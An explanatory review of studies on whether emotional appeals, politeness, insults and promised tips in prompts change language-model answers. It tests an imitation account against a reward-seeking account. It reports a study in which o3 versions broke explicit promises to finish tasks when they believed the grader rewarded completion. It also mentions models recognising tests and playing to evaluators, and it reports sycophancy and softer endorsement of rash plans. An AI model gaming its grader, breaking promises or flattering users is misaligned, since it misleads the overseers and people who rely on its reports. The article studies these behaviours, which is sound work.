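# Emotional appeals, politeness and tips in prompts: do language models imitate human text or pursue rewards?

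## What are the two explanations, and why do emotional prompts bear on them?

A language model is a program that has learned to predict text. It answers a prompt, the text a user or developer gives it, by generating a continuation. Many people add pleas, flattery, insults or promises of money to their prompts, hoping for a better answer, even though these additions don't help describe the task. Several research groups have run the same requests with and without them. The results bear on the more general question of whether language models' good answers reproduce patterns in human writing or come from the pursuit of some reward.

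Here is one request written four ways:

- Write a Python function that removes duplicate customers from a list.
- Write a Python function that removes duplicate customers from a list. This is very important to my career.
- Write a Python function that removes duplicate customers from a list. Try not to botch it this time, you useless thing.
- Write a Python function that removes duplicate customers from a list. I'll tip you $200 for a perfect solution.

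A programmer would write the same function for all four requests. The sentence about a career is an emotional appeal, which is added wording that states personal stakes, expresses a feeling or encourages the model, without offering it anything. The sentence about $200 makes the request a tip prompt, which promises the model payment for a good answer.

Researchers and hobbyists have tried each kind of addition. *Large Language Models Understand and Can be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (2023) tested a set of emotional sentences on two collections of language tasks. Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy*, reported a Penn State study in which ChatGPT answered 50 multiple-choice questions more accurately as the prompts grew ruder. According to Windows Central's *ChatGPT will provide more detailed and accurate responses*, tipping began as a joke on social media, and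 a programmer known as thebes then found that ChatGPT wrote longer answers when offered a bigger tip. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) tested promised tips ranging from $1 to $1,000 in a controlled study.

### From predicting text to answering questions

Developers build these models in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of mostly human writing. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B supplied George W. Bush and then continued, as a web page might, with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in an internet gambling law and a treaty on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, a model that had been through the second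 stage, answered the same prompt with two sentences giving Bush's name and the dates of his terms.

That second stage is post-training, which turns the text predictor into an assistant. The model first learns to predict example answers, the same way it learned to predict other text. It is then trained on scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people compare answers to the same prompt, and a separate program, the reward model, learns from their choices to score any answer. The language model then generates many answers, and the reward model scores them. A training algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the kinds of answers that score well more likely. A newer method replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests.

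Raters have preferences about tone as well as accuracy. Lambert imagines a user who is panicking about a presentation. A blunt reply would tell the user to practice and stop overthinking, while a warmer one would begin by acknowledging the stress. Developers use RLHF to make the warmer kind of reply more likely, so an assistant has usually had some training in answering upset people before any experimenter gives it an emotional appeal.

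### Training reward and promised reward

The score in RLHF is a training reward, which exists only during post-training and changes the model's parameters. A promised reward is a payment or benefit that someone mentions in a prompt, which doesn't affect the model's parameters and which the user normally never pays. Windows Central reported that ChatGPT declined the tip when thebes brought it up afterwards. The $200 in the prompt has no connection to any score unless the model learned some link between money and good answers in training.

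A model need not pursue even the reward used to train it. Alex Turner, who publishes as turntrout, argued this in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. If a person presses a reward button whenever an AI agent puts trash in a can, each press strengthens the computations that led to it, which were probably about trash and cans. The agent gets better at tidying, but it won't necessarily try to get the button pressed. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people do not organize their lives around that. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" to avoid the associations with pleasure.

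Because the two senses are distinct, some combinations that sound contradictory are possible. A model might aim at high training scores and be indifferent to money. Another might have no aims about its scores and still produce a more thorough answer after an offer of $200, because people do the same.

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some of that reasoning mentions reward, but this does not settle which explanation is right. In a later essay, turntrout points out that a line such as "To get higher reward, I should do X" has at least four readings. The model could be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, echoing what people write about AI, seeking reward as a step toward some other goal, or valuing reward for its own sake.

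### The imitation account and the reward-pursuit account

On the imitation account, these prompts work because similar wording precedes certain kinds of answers in human text. Nathan Bos, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, suggested in Scientific American's *Please Be Polite to ChatGPT* that a polite prompt may steer the model toward material from more courteous, and so probably more credible, parts of the internet, while a snarky one may steer it toward arguments on Reddit. Similarly, if offers of payment in human text tend to come before fuller and more careful work, a model that has learned the pattern will follow an offer of $200 with such work, without wanting the money or expecting to get it. This imitation can be sophisticated, since predicting a forum thread well requires keeping track of what each participant knows and wants. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and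 Olah, 2026) treats the assistant itself as a persona, a character that the model has learned to write as. The imitation account is most plausible if post-training mainly draws out what the base model could already do. Lambert thinks this is probably true only of lighter post-training, and developers now spend a growing share of their computing power on the heavier kind.

On the reward-pursuit account, the prompts work because the model acts to obtain a reward or approval, though not necessarily money. A model trained on scores may have learned to work out what its grader, the process that scores its answers, rewards. A mention of a career or a tip would then be a hint that this answer has to be good. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model more reward-seeking the more its behavior depends on its internal picture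 of the grader and of what earns a good score. Such a model is hard to spot because it behaves just like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. To separate the two, the team trained copies of intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and trained other copies on documents with the preferences reversed. Late in o3's reinforcement learning, the model broke an explicit promise to finish a task 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, against 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. This is strong evidence that training on scores can make a model follow its grader, though the versions tested had no safety training and the experiment did not involve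 tips. Since 2022, turntrout has also come to consider reward-seeking more likely, because pretraining gives a language model the concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins.

### The argument from resemblance

Both accounts allow a tip to improve an answer, so showing that tips work would not decide between them. Emotional appeals are useful here because they can carry the same urgency as a tip prompt without the offer. The argument runs like this:

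1. A tip prompt offers the model a payment. An emotional appeal offers it nothing.
2. Suppose that both change the model's answers in the same way.
3. The appeal's effect cannot come from an offer, because the appeal contains none.
4. Two effects that are alike probably have the same cause, so the offer is probably not what does the work in the tip prompt either.
5. People write both kinds of sentence to one another, and other people respond to both with more care. The shared cause may therefore be the patterns of writing and response that the model learned from human text.

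This is an inference to a likely cause and not a proof, and it leans on two premises that need testing.

The effects have to exist and be alike, and neither is safe to assume. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) found that fixed emotional openings usually changed accuracy only slightly, and that the changes varied with the task, the model and the emotion. If neither a plea nor a tip has an effect, there is nothing to explain. If a plea makes answers more accurate and a tip makes them longer, the effects are different, even if both please the user.

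The argument also holds only if a reward-pursuing model would *not* show the same likeness, and there is reason to doubt this. An employee who works late for a bonus may work just as late when a colleague begs for help, which doesn't mean the bonus failed to motivate them. Similarly, a model that aimed at approval could treat both a plea and a tip as signs that someone will judge the answer closely. Both accounts would then predict the likeness, and telling them apart would take a different experiment.

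The opposite mistake is also possible, since a model that pursued rewards might ignore a tip. Højmark and colleagues chose not to state the grader's preferences in the prompt because the model would probably disbelieve implausible claims there, and because a capable model may recognize a test and act on what it thinks the evaluator wants. Both problems seem to apply to a stranger's promise of $200 to a computer program.

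### Promised pay for AI agents

The dispute matters in practice to anyone who hopes to motivate an AI agent (a system that carries out a delegated task largely by itself) by promising it pay. In *Teaming Up with AI*, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) propose contracts that tie payment to the quality of the result, as an employer might with a salesperson. They model the agent as maximizing what the user pays minus the cost of doing the task. They concede that this model partly conflates the agent with the company that provides it, and that an agent's responsiveness to incentives is "less clear" than a human worker's and depends on its training.

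That conflation matters because a contract that pays the company can work whatever goes on inside the model. The company decides which model handles the job and how much computation it gets. In one of Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen's cases, a customer wants the best of three OpenAI models to write an answer but cannot see which one did. The contract they describe pays $0.47 for a short answer that compares well with a reference answer, and $0.03 for a long one. It depends on a person or routing software that prefers more money to less, whereas a promise typed into a prompt reaches only the model.

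Writers on the regulation of AI agents disagree about whether promising a model a reward could change its behavior. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that pay-for-performance cannot readily apply to AI agents unless developers instill some notion of self-interest in them, which might make them less aligned with their users. On that view, agents usually fail because they lack competence, which more motivation would not fix. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues the opposite, that competent agents pursue goals and so will respond to outside incentives, including legal liability, if the incentives help or hinder those goals and the agents know about them. The first condition leaves open whether money serves any goal that a language model has.

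*Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that promising payment makes models more accurate. The experiment ran 23 models on eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, including adding numbers, counting zeros in a grid and solving small sudoku puzzles, with 20 attempts per model and task. One version of the instructions promised $0.50 for each correct answer and another said there was no payment. Average accuracy was 68.6% with the promise and 68.1% without it, a difference well within chance. Accuracy on four of the tasks was already 90% or better under neutral instructions, so a promise had little room to help there, but the other four left plenty of room for improvement.

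Belotti and colleagues explain the result by arguing that a language model can't adjust its effort, since every query triggers a fixed computation. That seems too strong for models that can vary how much reasoning they write before answering. The result is also hard to explain as simple imitation. Two further versions of the instructions told the model that it was a human participant in an experiment. Human writing would suggest that someone in that role responds at least somewhat to pay, but accuracy was 68.6% both with and without the money.

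## Do emotional appeals change how well models perform?

The argument from resemblance depends on emotional appeals having some effect of their own. The best-known evidence that they do is a 2023 paper by Cheng Li and eight colleagues, *Large Language Models Understand and Can be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*. It reported that sentences such as "This is very important to my career" raised scores by 8% on one collection of tasks and by 115% on another. Both figures are for the best of eleven sentences, and the average sentence had a much smaller effect. In later experiments, emotional wording has usually changed accuracy on questions with one right answer by a point or two at most, although two OpenAI models wrote noticeably better code. Emotional wording has clearer effects on the advice models give, and can make that advice worse.

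### The EmotionPrompt experiments

The team called its technique EmotionPrompt. It adds one of eleven sentences, based on psychological theories of motivation, after the ordinary prompt. The team tested it on 45 tasks with six models: Flan-T5-Large, Vicuna, Llama 2, BLOOM, ChatGPT and GPT-4. Instruction Induction supplied 24 simple tasks, such as making a word plural or adding two numbers, scored by the percentage of correct answers. The other 21 tasks, from BIG-Bench, are harder, and their scores are scaled so that 0 means no better than guessing and 100 means as good as a human expert.

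Several of the eleven sentences are hardly emotional. One is a request for a confidence score between 0 and 1, another is "Are you sure?", and a third is a suggestion to take another look at the answer. These might help because they prompt the model to do something. The addition that did best on BIG-Bench combined a sentence about the user's career with requests for a confidence score and a short explanation of the answer. The career sentence alone did best on Instruction Induction but poorly on BIG-Bench.

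### Where the gains of 8% and 115% come from

The team used prompts written by people and prompts written by a program called Automatic Prompt Engineer. On Instruction Induction they also repeated both with five worked examples in the prompt. That makes six comparisons, each averaged over the six models:

| Tasks and prompts | No added sentence | Average of the eleven | Best of the eleven | Gain from the best |
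|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction Induction, human-written | 51.65 | 51.98 | 55.24 | 7.0% |
| Instruction Induction, machine-written | 48.75 | 48.84 | 52.35 | 7.4% |
| Instruction Induction, human-written, with examples | 47.97 | 50.02 | 52.40 | 9.2% |
| Instruction Induction, machine-written, with examples | 46.68 | 48.41 | 50.62 | 8.4% |
| BIG-Bench, human-written | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 | 17.3% |
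| BIG-Bench, machine-written | 2.39 | 5.20 | 7.47 | 212.6% |

The published 8.00% is the mean of the four Instruction Induction gains in the last column, and the published 115% is the mean of two very different BIG-Bench gains. The best emotional sentence improved the BIG-Bench score by about 17% with human-written prompts and by about 213% with machine-written ones. The second gain is that large only because the score started at 2.39, close to guessing, so a rise of five points was a large percentage. Even with the best emotional sentence, the machine-written prompts scored lower than the human-written prompts did without one.

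Picking the best of eleven added sentences would produce an apparent gain even if none of them helped on average. Suppose a task has 100 questions, and any added sentence changes the result on ten of them, with each change equally likely to be for better or worse. The average effect is zero, but in a single test a sentence will typically gain or lose about three questions. The best of eleven such sentences will gain about five. The plain prompt's score gets no similar boost because there is only one plain prompt to test.

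The size of this inflation depends on how the team picked the winning sentence. Much of the luck would average out if they chose one sentence for all tasks, but not if they chose the best sentence for each task. The paper's description fits either method. Most of the Instruction Induction tasks had 100 test questions, but one had 15 and another had 16, so a single answer on either of those could move accuracy by more than six percentage points. The team also found larger gains at settings that make a model's output more random. Luck would produce that pattern, but so could a real effect. A fair test would choose the sentence on one set of questions and measure its effect on another.

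The column for the average sentence avoids this problem. On human-written Instruction Induction prompts without examples, accuracy rose only from 51.65 to 51.98. Three of the six models improved and three got worse. Vicuna rose from 44.91 to 50.56, while GPT-4, the strongest, fell from 80.75 to 78.96.

The rows with examples are better evidence for an effect. In those rows, the average sentence added about two points, and all six models improved with human-written prompts. But the experiment had no placebo sentence of similar length without emotional, social or incentive content, so we can't tell whether the emotion helped or whether any extra sentence would have.

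### Truthfulness and human ratings

The same team reported that emotional sentences made models more truthful. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to draw out false answers. It scores each answer separately for truth and informativeness, because "I don't know" is true but useless. With the plain prompt, 77% of Vicuna's answers were true and 32% were informative. When the team added a question about whether that was its final answer and a suggestion to take another look, the figures became 100% and 0%, apparently because Vicuna had stopped answering the questions.

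The published gains of 19% in truthfulness and 12% in informativeness match the average rise in percentage points if the best added sentence is chosen separately for each measure, and often these were different sentences. ChatGPT was most informative, at 94%, when the prompt asked for a confidence score, but the same request cut its truthfulness from 75% to 61%. Averaged over all the added sentences, truthfulness across the three models tested rose by about 3 points and informativeness fell by about 5. Only ChatGPT improved on both measures, with truthfulness rising from 75% to 80% and informativeness from 53% to 68%.

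In one study, 106 people, nearly all of them students, rated GPT-4's answers to 30 questions with and without an emotional addition to the prompt. They rated quality, truthfulness and responsibility from 1 to 5, and the emotional versions scored 10.9% higher on average. This suggests that an emotional appeal can change a long answer in ways that people like. However, everyone rated the same 60 answers, one of each kind per question, so the ratings are better evidence about those answers than about what GPT-4 would write if asked again. The top mark for quality also required illustrative examples, which favors fuller answers whether or not they are more accurate. In one of the two cases where the emotional version did worse, it used absolute words such as "completely" where the plain answer had hedged.

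### Discouraging sentences

In *NegativePrompt*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) wrote ten negative sentences and tested them on five models with the same 45 tasks. Some sentences suggested that a task was beyond the model's skill, and others mentioned jealousy or regret. The headline gains of 12.89% and 46.25% also come from the best sentence. With the average sentence, accuracy on human-written Instruction Induction prompts fell from 56.08 to 54.37 when the prompts had no examples and rose from 59.47 to 64.15 when they did.

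Encouraging and discouraging sentences both did little or nothing on plain prompts and helped somewhat when examples followed. If opposite emotional messages have similar effects, the emotion is probably not the cause. Extra words between the instruction and the examples may be enough to cause the improvement.

The two studies also report very different scores for plain prompts. On human-written Instruction Induction prompts, Wang and colleagues recorded 54.85 for Llama 2 without examples and 59.39 with them, while the EmotionPrompt team had recorded 33.46 and 5.08. The 28-point drop when examples were added was probably caused by the format of the model's answers or the way the test reads them. The studies may have used different versions of Llama 2 or different scoring, but the gap between their baselines is much larger than any effect of emotion that they found.

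### Newer tests on questions with one right answer

*Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* is a more careful test of fixed emotional sentences. For each question, GPT-4o wrote an opening of five to eight words that expressed the user's happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise. One example is "I feel like crying over this mess." The question stayed the same. The questions came from six collections covering school mathematics, medical exams, reading comprehension, common sense, social situations and difficult reasoning puzzles. The main models were Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.2, with randomness turned off.

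Most of the changes were close to zero, though performance on common-sense questions tended to fall slightly. The biggest differences were on social questions, where the same emotion could help one model and hurt another, and no single emotion was best overall. This is plausible, because a user's mood could be relevant to a question about how people feel but not to a sum. The openings expressed moods, not personal stakes, so the results are less informative about sentences like the one about a career.

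The researchers ran two more checks on the medical questions. In the first, they varied the strength of the emotion, from "I am sad" to "I am extremely sad", and found only a slight downward trend in accuracy. In the second, they compared emotional openings written by four graduate students with GPT-4o's, and neither kind had a consistent advantage on Qwen3-14B. This comparison used only 219 questions, so it could easily have missed a difference of a point or two, but it makes it unlikely that the weak results came from GPT-4o imitating human feeling badly.

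In the mathematics tests, paraphrasing a problem lowered accuracy more than opening with an emotional sentence did. The researchers used grade-school word problems from GSM8K and added a fourth model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS. They placed the emotional sentence before, inside or after the problem, and in another version they paraphrased the problem itself. Averaged over the four models and six emotions, an emotional opening lowered accuracy by about a quarter of a percentage point. Paraphrasing lowered it by about 3.4 points. Llama 3.3 scored 95.00% on the original problems, between 94.62% and 95.12% with emotional openings, and between 87.18% and 93.32% on the paraphrases.

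This shows that rewriting a problem can lower scores much more than adding emotional text before it. But the researchers produced a separate set of paraphrases for each emotion and reported no neutral set, so emotion might still explain some of the drop. The surprised paraphrases lowered scores the most for all four models, by between 6.6 and 7.8 points.

*TEMPER* (2026) helps explain how emotional rewriting causes mistakes. Its rewrites put emotional language into the problems themselves, describing a speed as "pathetic" and a trip as "nauseating". In 49% of the resulting failures, the emotional wording made a condition of the problem less clear, for example by leading the model to ignore someone's initial savings. In another 30%, the model lost track of a key number or quantity, for example by calculating a one-way trip instead of a round trip. This kind of error was 6.7 times as common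 with emotional framing as without it. An emotional sentence separate from the problem leaves the conditions and numbers intact, which may be why it does so little harm.

### Choosing an emotion for each question

*Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* argues that emotion can help, but that the right emotion varies from question to question, so gains and losses cancel out in the average. The paper introduces EmotionRL, a system built to exploit this variation.

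They first ran each training question through the model six times, once with each emotion, and recorded which versions produced the right answer. They then trained a small network to read a question and choose an emotion. If only one of the six versions was right, the training target gave that emotion a weight of about 35% and the others about 13% each. If all six were right or all six were wrong, every emotion got an equal weight, so the network learned no preference. For each new question, the network picked an emotion and the language model answered once.

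EmotionRL matched or beat the average fixed emotion on all five question sets tested, and it removed the losses that fixed emotions had caused on several of them. Its network chose emotions without seeing the test answers, whereas the EmotionPrompt figures came from selecting the best results afterward.

The comparison still favors the network, which learned from a training set with known answers, while the baseline was the average score across six emotions, including those that worked badly. A system could beat that average just by learning to avoid the worst emotion, without matching emotions to individual questions. On GSM8K, for instance, GPT-OSS averaged 93.71% over the six emotional openings, but always using the happy one would have scored 94.90%.

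A fairer comparison would be with the single emotion that did best on the training questions. If the network beat that, the result would support the claim that different questions need different emotions. To show that emotion matters at all, the team would also have to train a network to choose among six emotionally neutral sentences for comparison, since any six slightly different prompts will succeed on slightly different questions.

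*How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (2026) goes further and argues that emotion is "not a minor perturbation". It bases this on comparing the best-performing emotional state with the neutral baseline, which has the same flaw as taking the best of eleven sentences.

### Accuracy and eagerness to please

Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, tested joy, encouragement, anger and insecurity on GPT-4o mini. Encouraging prompts written by people changed accuracy the most, raising it from 91% to 93%. Anger lowered it by less than 0.1 percentage points. These differences are too small to mean much, because accuracy without emotional wording ranged from 89% to 93% between comparisons.

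The team also studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy. GPT-4o mini gave feedback on arguments, mathematical solutions and poems, with and without an emotional addition to the request. It then judged which of the two pieces of feedback was more positive, so 50% would mean no difference. When GPT-4o mini had written the encouraging additions itself, it judged the feedback given with them more positive in 73% of comparisons for mathematics, 62% for arguments and 61% for poems. When people had written the encouraging additions, the figures were 48%, 53% and 39%.

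Patel and colleagues conclude that positive emotion increases sycophancy, but encouragement had this effect only with the machine-written prompts. The same model wrote most of the prompts, gave the feedback and judged it, so it may have been reacting to its own style. The team ran no significance tests. The more positive feedback may also have been accurate for some of the poems.

### Code and reasoning models

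The largest recent gains from an appeal to stakes are in programming. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) tested five OpenAI models on 164 short Python problems, running each solution against hidden tests. Some prompts began with a moderate appeal for thorough and accurate work, and others with an emergency in which a live system had failed and someone's job was at risk. The team combined these appeals with different output formats and roles for the model, such as senior developer.

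Averaged over those combinations, the emergency raised GPT-4o mini's success rate from 76.6% to 80.2% and GPT-4o's from 80.8% to 83.5%. Some gains were larger without a special format or role. The emergency raised GPT-4o mini's rate from 73.8% to 82.9% (15 more problems solved), and the moderate appeal raised GPT-4o's from 79.3% to 87.8%. The moderate appeal includes a real instruction to be thorough, but the emergency adds nothing to the task. On the newer GPT-4.1, the emergency made almost no difference (88.7% and 89.1%). That model had less room to improve, and OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions more closely.

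The fifth model, o3-mini, is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in hidden text before it answers. It solved only 59.8% of the problems with the plain prompt but at least 77% with any addition, including an appeal alone. However, asking for the answer in JSON, a data format, raised the score to about 88%, and that request has no emotional content. Jadhav and colleagues think that a fixed format complements the model's hidden reasoning. It seems at least as likely that the software for extracting code from the answers often failed when the prompt was plain. Under either explanation, the o3-mini results are not evidence that reasoning models respond to emotion.

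In *Do Influence Tactics Matter?*, Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger programming experiment, with about 180,000 answers from five open-weight models. Their prompts included a personal appeal that called the model a good friend and an inspirational appeal about helping people get a first job. They emphasize that prompts that applied pressure led to less correct and less secure code.

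Their repeated runs also indicate roughly how much results vary by chance. Running identical prompts again changed the team's measurements by 27% on average on SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to repair real software, compared with about 1% on self-contained coding puzzles. Researchers who run each prompt only once on realistic software tasks could therefore easily mistake chance variation for an effect of wording.

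### Advice and open-ended behavior

An emotional appeal can change a response more when the question has no single right answer. In *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement*, Shin, Han and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial models with simulated users who asked about rash plans. One user wanted to quit an office job to write full time, with about 500 followers, $75 a month from writing and six months of savings. The others planned to borrow money for a three-month-old online shop or to move abroad without a job or visa.

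Each user gave the same facts in one of three ways: in a single message, over several unemotional messages, or over the same number of messages with expressions of distress added. The second version is a good control for length, because emotional conversations tend to be longer. Another model then scored how strongly each reply endorsed the plan, from 0 to 100. The averages were 12.2 for the single message, 18.6 for the longer unemotional conversation and 31.5 for the distressed one. The difference between the first two averages could easily be due to chance, but the increase from the second to the third almost certainly isn't.

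Distress raised the scores of five of the six models, by 10.4 points (GPT-5.4-mini) to 22.6 points (Gemini 3.1 Pro). Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 10.1 to 6.9, a change that could easily be due to chance. The overall effect was almost the same with a second judge from a different company. Two human coders ranked a sample of replies in broadly the same order as the automatic judge.

Four of the eight items in the score are encouragement, optimism, praise and supportive tone, and the other four cover warnings and cautions. A reply that comforted a desperate user and then gave the same advice would therefore count as a stronger endorsement. Some of the 12.9-point rise is probably kindness rather than worse judgment, and separate results for the warnings would show how much. Even so, an appeal that offered the models nothing changed their replies far more than emotional openings changed their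 answers to arithmetic problems. The imitation account would predict this kind of effect, because people also tend to soften their advice to someone in distress, but a model trained to win approval might soften its advice too.

Extra training in warmth can also make a model's factual answers less accurate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) compared models trained this way with the originals. The warmer models' error rate was 6.8 percentage points higher on plain questions and 11.9 points higher when the user expressed sadness.

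Santana and Vico (2026), in *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models*, controlled for wording better than most studies in this area. They gave a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, 50 tasks with a tool that never worked. With no intervention, the model gave up on 4 tasks. When it received a sympathetic first-person message after repeated failures, saying that the problem was not its fault and that it could stop, it gave up on 18, which is sensible when the tool is broken.

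The message added permission to stop as well as sympathy. But when Santana and Vico put the same reassurance and permission into an impersonal system notice, the model gave up on only 7 tasks. It gave up on 4 when the words of the sympathetic message were scrambled, when it received an ordinary technical notice, and when it received no message. In this case, at least, extra text alone had no effect, and the personal wording had an effect beyond that of the permission.

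## Do politeness, rudeness and flattery change the answers?

Polite phrases and insults offer a model no reward and, unlike many emotional appeals, mention no personal stakes, so any effect on the answers must come from their tone or some other property of the added words. In most experiments, changing the tone has moved accuracy by at most a few percentage points, and the direction has varied with the model and the exact wording. Severe abuse, however, lowered the scores of two older models. Answer length has changed more than accuracy, but many of the rude prompts also told the model to be brief.

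### Eight levels of politeness

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Respect LLMs?*, ran an early test that later studies usually cite. They wrote eight versions of each instruction in English, Chinese and Japanese, from very courteous to abusive, and asked native speakers to rank them. The English speakers' average ranking matched the intended order. The team then combined the English versions with 5,700 questions from MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. These are the percentages of correct answers, along with what each prompt told the model about giving reasons:

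| Politeness level | Wording about reasons | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (politest) | "you don't need to provide any reasons" | 60.02 | 75.82 | 55.11 |
| 7 | "you don't have to provide any reasons" | 58.32 | 78.74 | 55.26 |
| 6 | "No need for any reasons" | 57.96 | 78.56 | 52.23 |
| 5 | "without reasons" | 58.07 | 78.21 | 50.82 |
| 4 | "Do not give reasons" | 57.86 | 79.09 | 51.74 |
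| 3 | "You cannot give any reasons" | 59.44 | 73.86 | 49.02 |
| 2 | "Never give reasons" | 57.14 | 76.56 | 51.28 |
| 1 (rudest) | "you know what will happen if I see any reasons" | 51.93 | 76.47 | 28.44 |

GPT-3.5 scored highest with the politest prompt and lowest with the rudest, which called it a "scum bag". Its scores followed no steady trend in between, and the second-best came from level 3, a brusque prompt. GPT-4's scores showed no steady trend across the politeness levels. Its best and worst scores came from neighboring levels, and it did slightly better with the rudest prompt than with the politest. The best levels in Chinese and Japanese were different from these.

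Llama 2's score at the rudest level is close to the 25% that guessing would produce, perhaps because the model often refused to answer. In a separate test that asked models to label sentences as positive, neutral or negative, Llama 2 tended to refuse at the rudest level and explain why at length. Llama 2's base model still scored 51.19 on the exam questions at that level.

The prompts also differed in how strongly they discouraged explanations. The polite ones told the model it needn't give reasons, the plain ones forbade reasons, and the rudest one threatened the model if it gave any. Models often answer hard questions better when they write out their reasoning. Yin and colleagues also counted an answer as correct if it contained the right option's number anywhere, which favors longer answers. The politer prompts could therefore have gained points just by allowing more explanation.

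Levels 5 and 4 allow the cleanest comparison because both ask for the number alone and differ mainly in the word "please". The two scores are less than a point apart for all three models.

The team also asked for two- or three-sentence summaries of 500 news articles. GPT-4's summaries averaged 68 words with the politest prompt and 61 with the rudest, and GPT-3.5's went from 64 to 56. Llama 2's fell from 84 with the politest prompt to 76 with the neutral one, then rose to 83 when the prompt was abusive. Two automatic measures of how closely the summaries matched reference versions barely changed.

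Yin and colleagues suggest that models write more after a polite request because courteous, formal language often accompanies long instructional texts. A simpler explanation is that the politest prompt invited the model to "feel free" to write two or three sentences, while the plainer ones set a firm limit. The prompts at politeness levels 5 and 4 set nearly the same limit, and removing "please" between them had no consistent effect. GPT-4's summaries shrank from 65 words to 59, but GPT-3.5's grew from 55 to 59.

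### The study in which rudeness helped

The Penn State finding that rudeness makes ChatGPT more accurate rests on a small test. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) had ChatGPT write 50 questions on subjects such as mathematics, history and science, and the answer key. Except in the neutral version, they put a short phrase before each question, such as "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" or "Hey gofer, figure this out." They gave every version to GPT-4o ten times and asked for only the letter of the answer.

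Average accuracy rose with rudeness, from 80.8% for very polite prompts to 81.4% for polite, 82.2% for neutral, 82.8% for rude and 84.8% for very rude. The test had only 50 questions, so the four-point gap between the extremes equals two questions.

The researchers reported that this gap was statistically significant, based on a t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than the scatter in the scores would explain. They ran the questions ten times in each tone, and GPT-4o gave nearly the same answers every time, so there was little scatter. The very polite scores were all between 80% and 82%, and the very rude ones were all between 82% and 86%. The test therefore shows that GPT-4o would probably do better with the insults if someone asked it the same 50 questions again.

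This result doesn't show that insults would help with other questions. Repeating a question ten times measures more accurately how the model handles that question, but gives no information about questions outside the test. Suppose tone changed the answers to only two of the 50 questions, and each change was equally likely to help or hurt. There would be a one in four chance that both changes favored rudeness, and the t-test could then still give a highly significant result.

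Dobariya and Kumar (2026) ran the 50 questions again in February 2026, in a follow-up also titled *Mind Your Tone*, and the advantage of rudeness almost disappeared. GPT-4o scored 82.2% with very polite prompts and 82.6% with very rude ones. Neutral prompts now did worst, at 80.4%. Very polite prompts had been significantly worse than neutral ones on a t-test in 2025, but were significantly better in the repeat. OpenAI may have changed GPT-4o in the meantime, but the reversal is a good reason not to treat either result as a general fact about tone.

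The repeat included three other models. Two answered at least 97% of the questions correctly in every tone, so they had almost no room to improve. The third, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, scored 84% on the neutral prompts, 90% on the very polite ones and 92% on the very rude ones. For that model, almost any added phrase seems to have helped, whether courteous or insulting.

### Larger tests of accuracy

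In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested one very polite and one very rude phrase from the Penn State study on 1,446 questions about anatomy, astronomy, biology, American history, philosophy and law. They used GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. They averaged ten runs for each question and calculated margins of error from the variation between questions, so their results are better evidence of how tone would affect other questions of the same kind.

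Very rude prompts did slightly worse, if tone made any difference. They scored lower than neutral or very polite prompts in 27 of 36 comparisons and higher in 5, usually by less than two points. Most of these differences could be due to chance. Only four of all 54 comparisons, including those between very polite and neutral prompts, were statistically significant. About three would be significant by chance even if tone had no effect.

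The clearest result was for Llama 4 Scout, whose accuracy on the three humanities subjects combined was 1.9 points lower with the insult than with the neutral prompt (margin of error 1.2 points). GPT-4o mini's accuracy on philosophy fell by 3.1 points with the insult, but it also fell by 2.1 points with the courteous phrase. Gemini 2.0 Flash showed no reliable effect anywhere.

Small tests of tone likely disagree because the effect of tone varies from question to question, according to *Prompting Science Report 1*, a Wharton School study (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025). The team asked each of 198 very difficult science questions 100 times per prompt. One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another began "I order you to answer the following question". On one question, GPT-4o's success rates with these two prompts differed by 61 percentage points. On another, they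 differed by 63 points in the opposite direction.

Differences that large are too big to be run-to-run noise, so the wording did matter for those questions. But it helped on some and hurt on others, and the effects mostly cancelled out over the whole set. On one measure, the number of questions that a model got right in most of its attempts, GPT-4o mini did about 7 points better with "Please". GPT-4o did 4 points better with "I order you", although that difference could be due to chance. A test with only 50 questions could easily happen to include a few more that favor one tone, which would be enough to produce the original Penn State result.

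An instruction about format affected correctness more than either tone did. When Meincke and colleagues removed a sentence telling the model how to format its answer, the share of questions answered correctly in all 100 attempts fell by 8.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 12.1 for GPT-4o mini.
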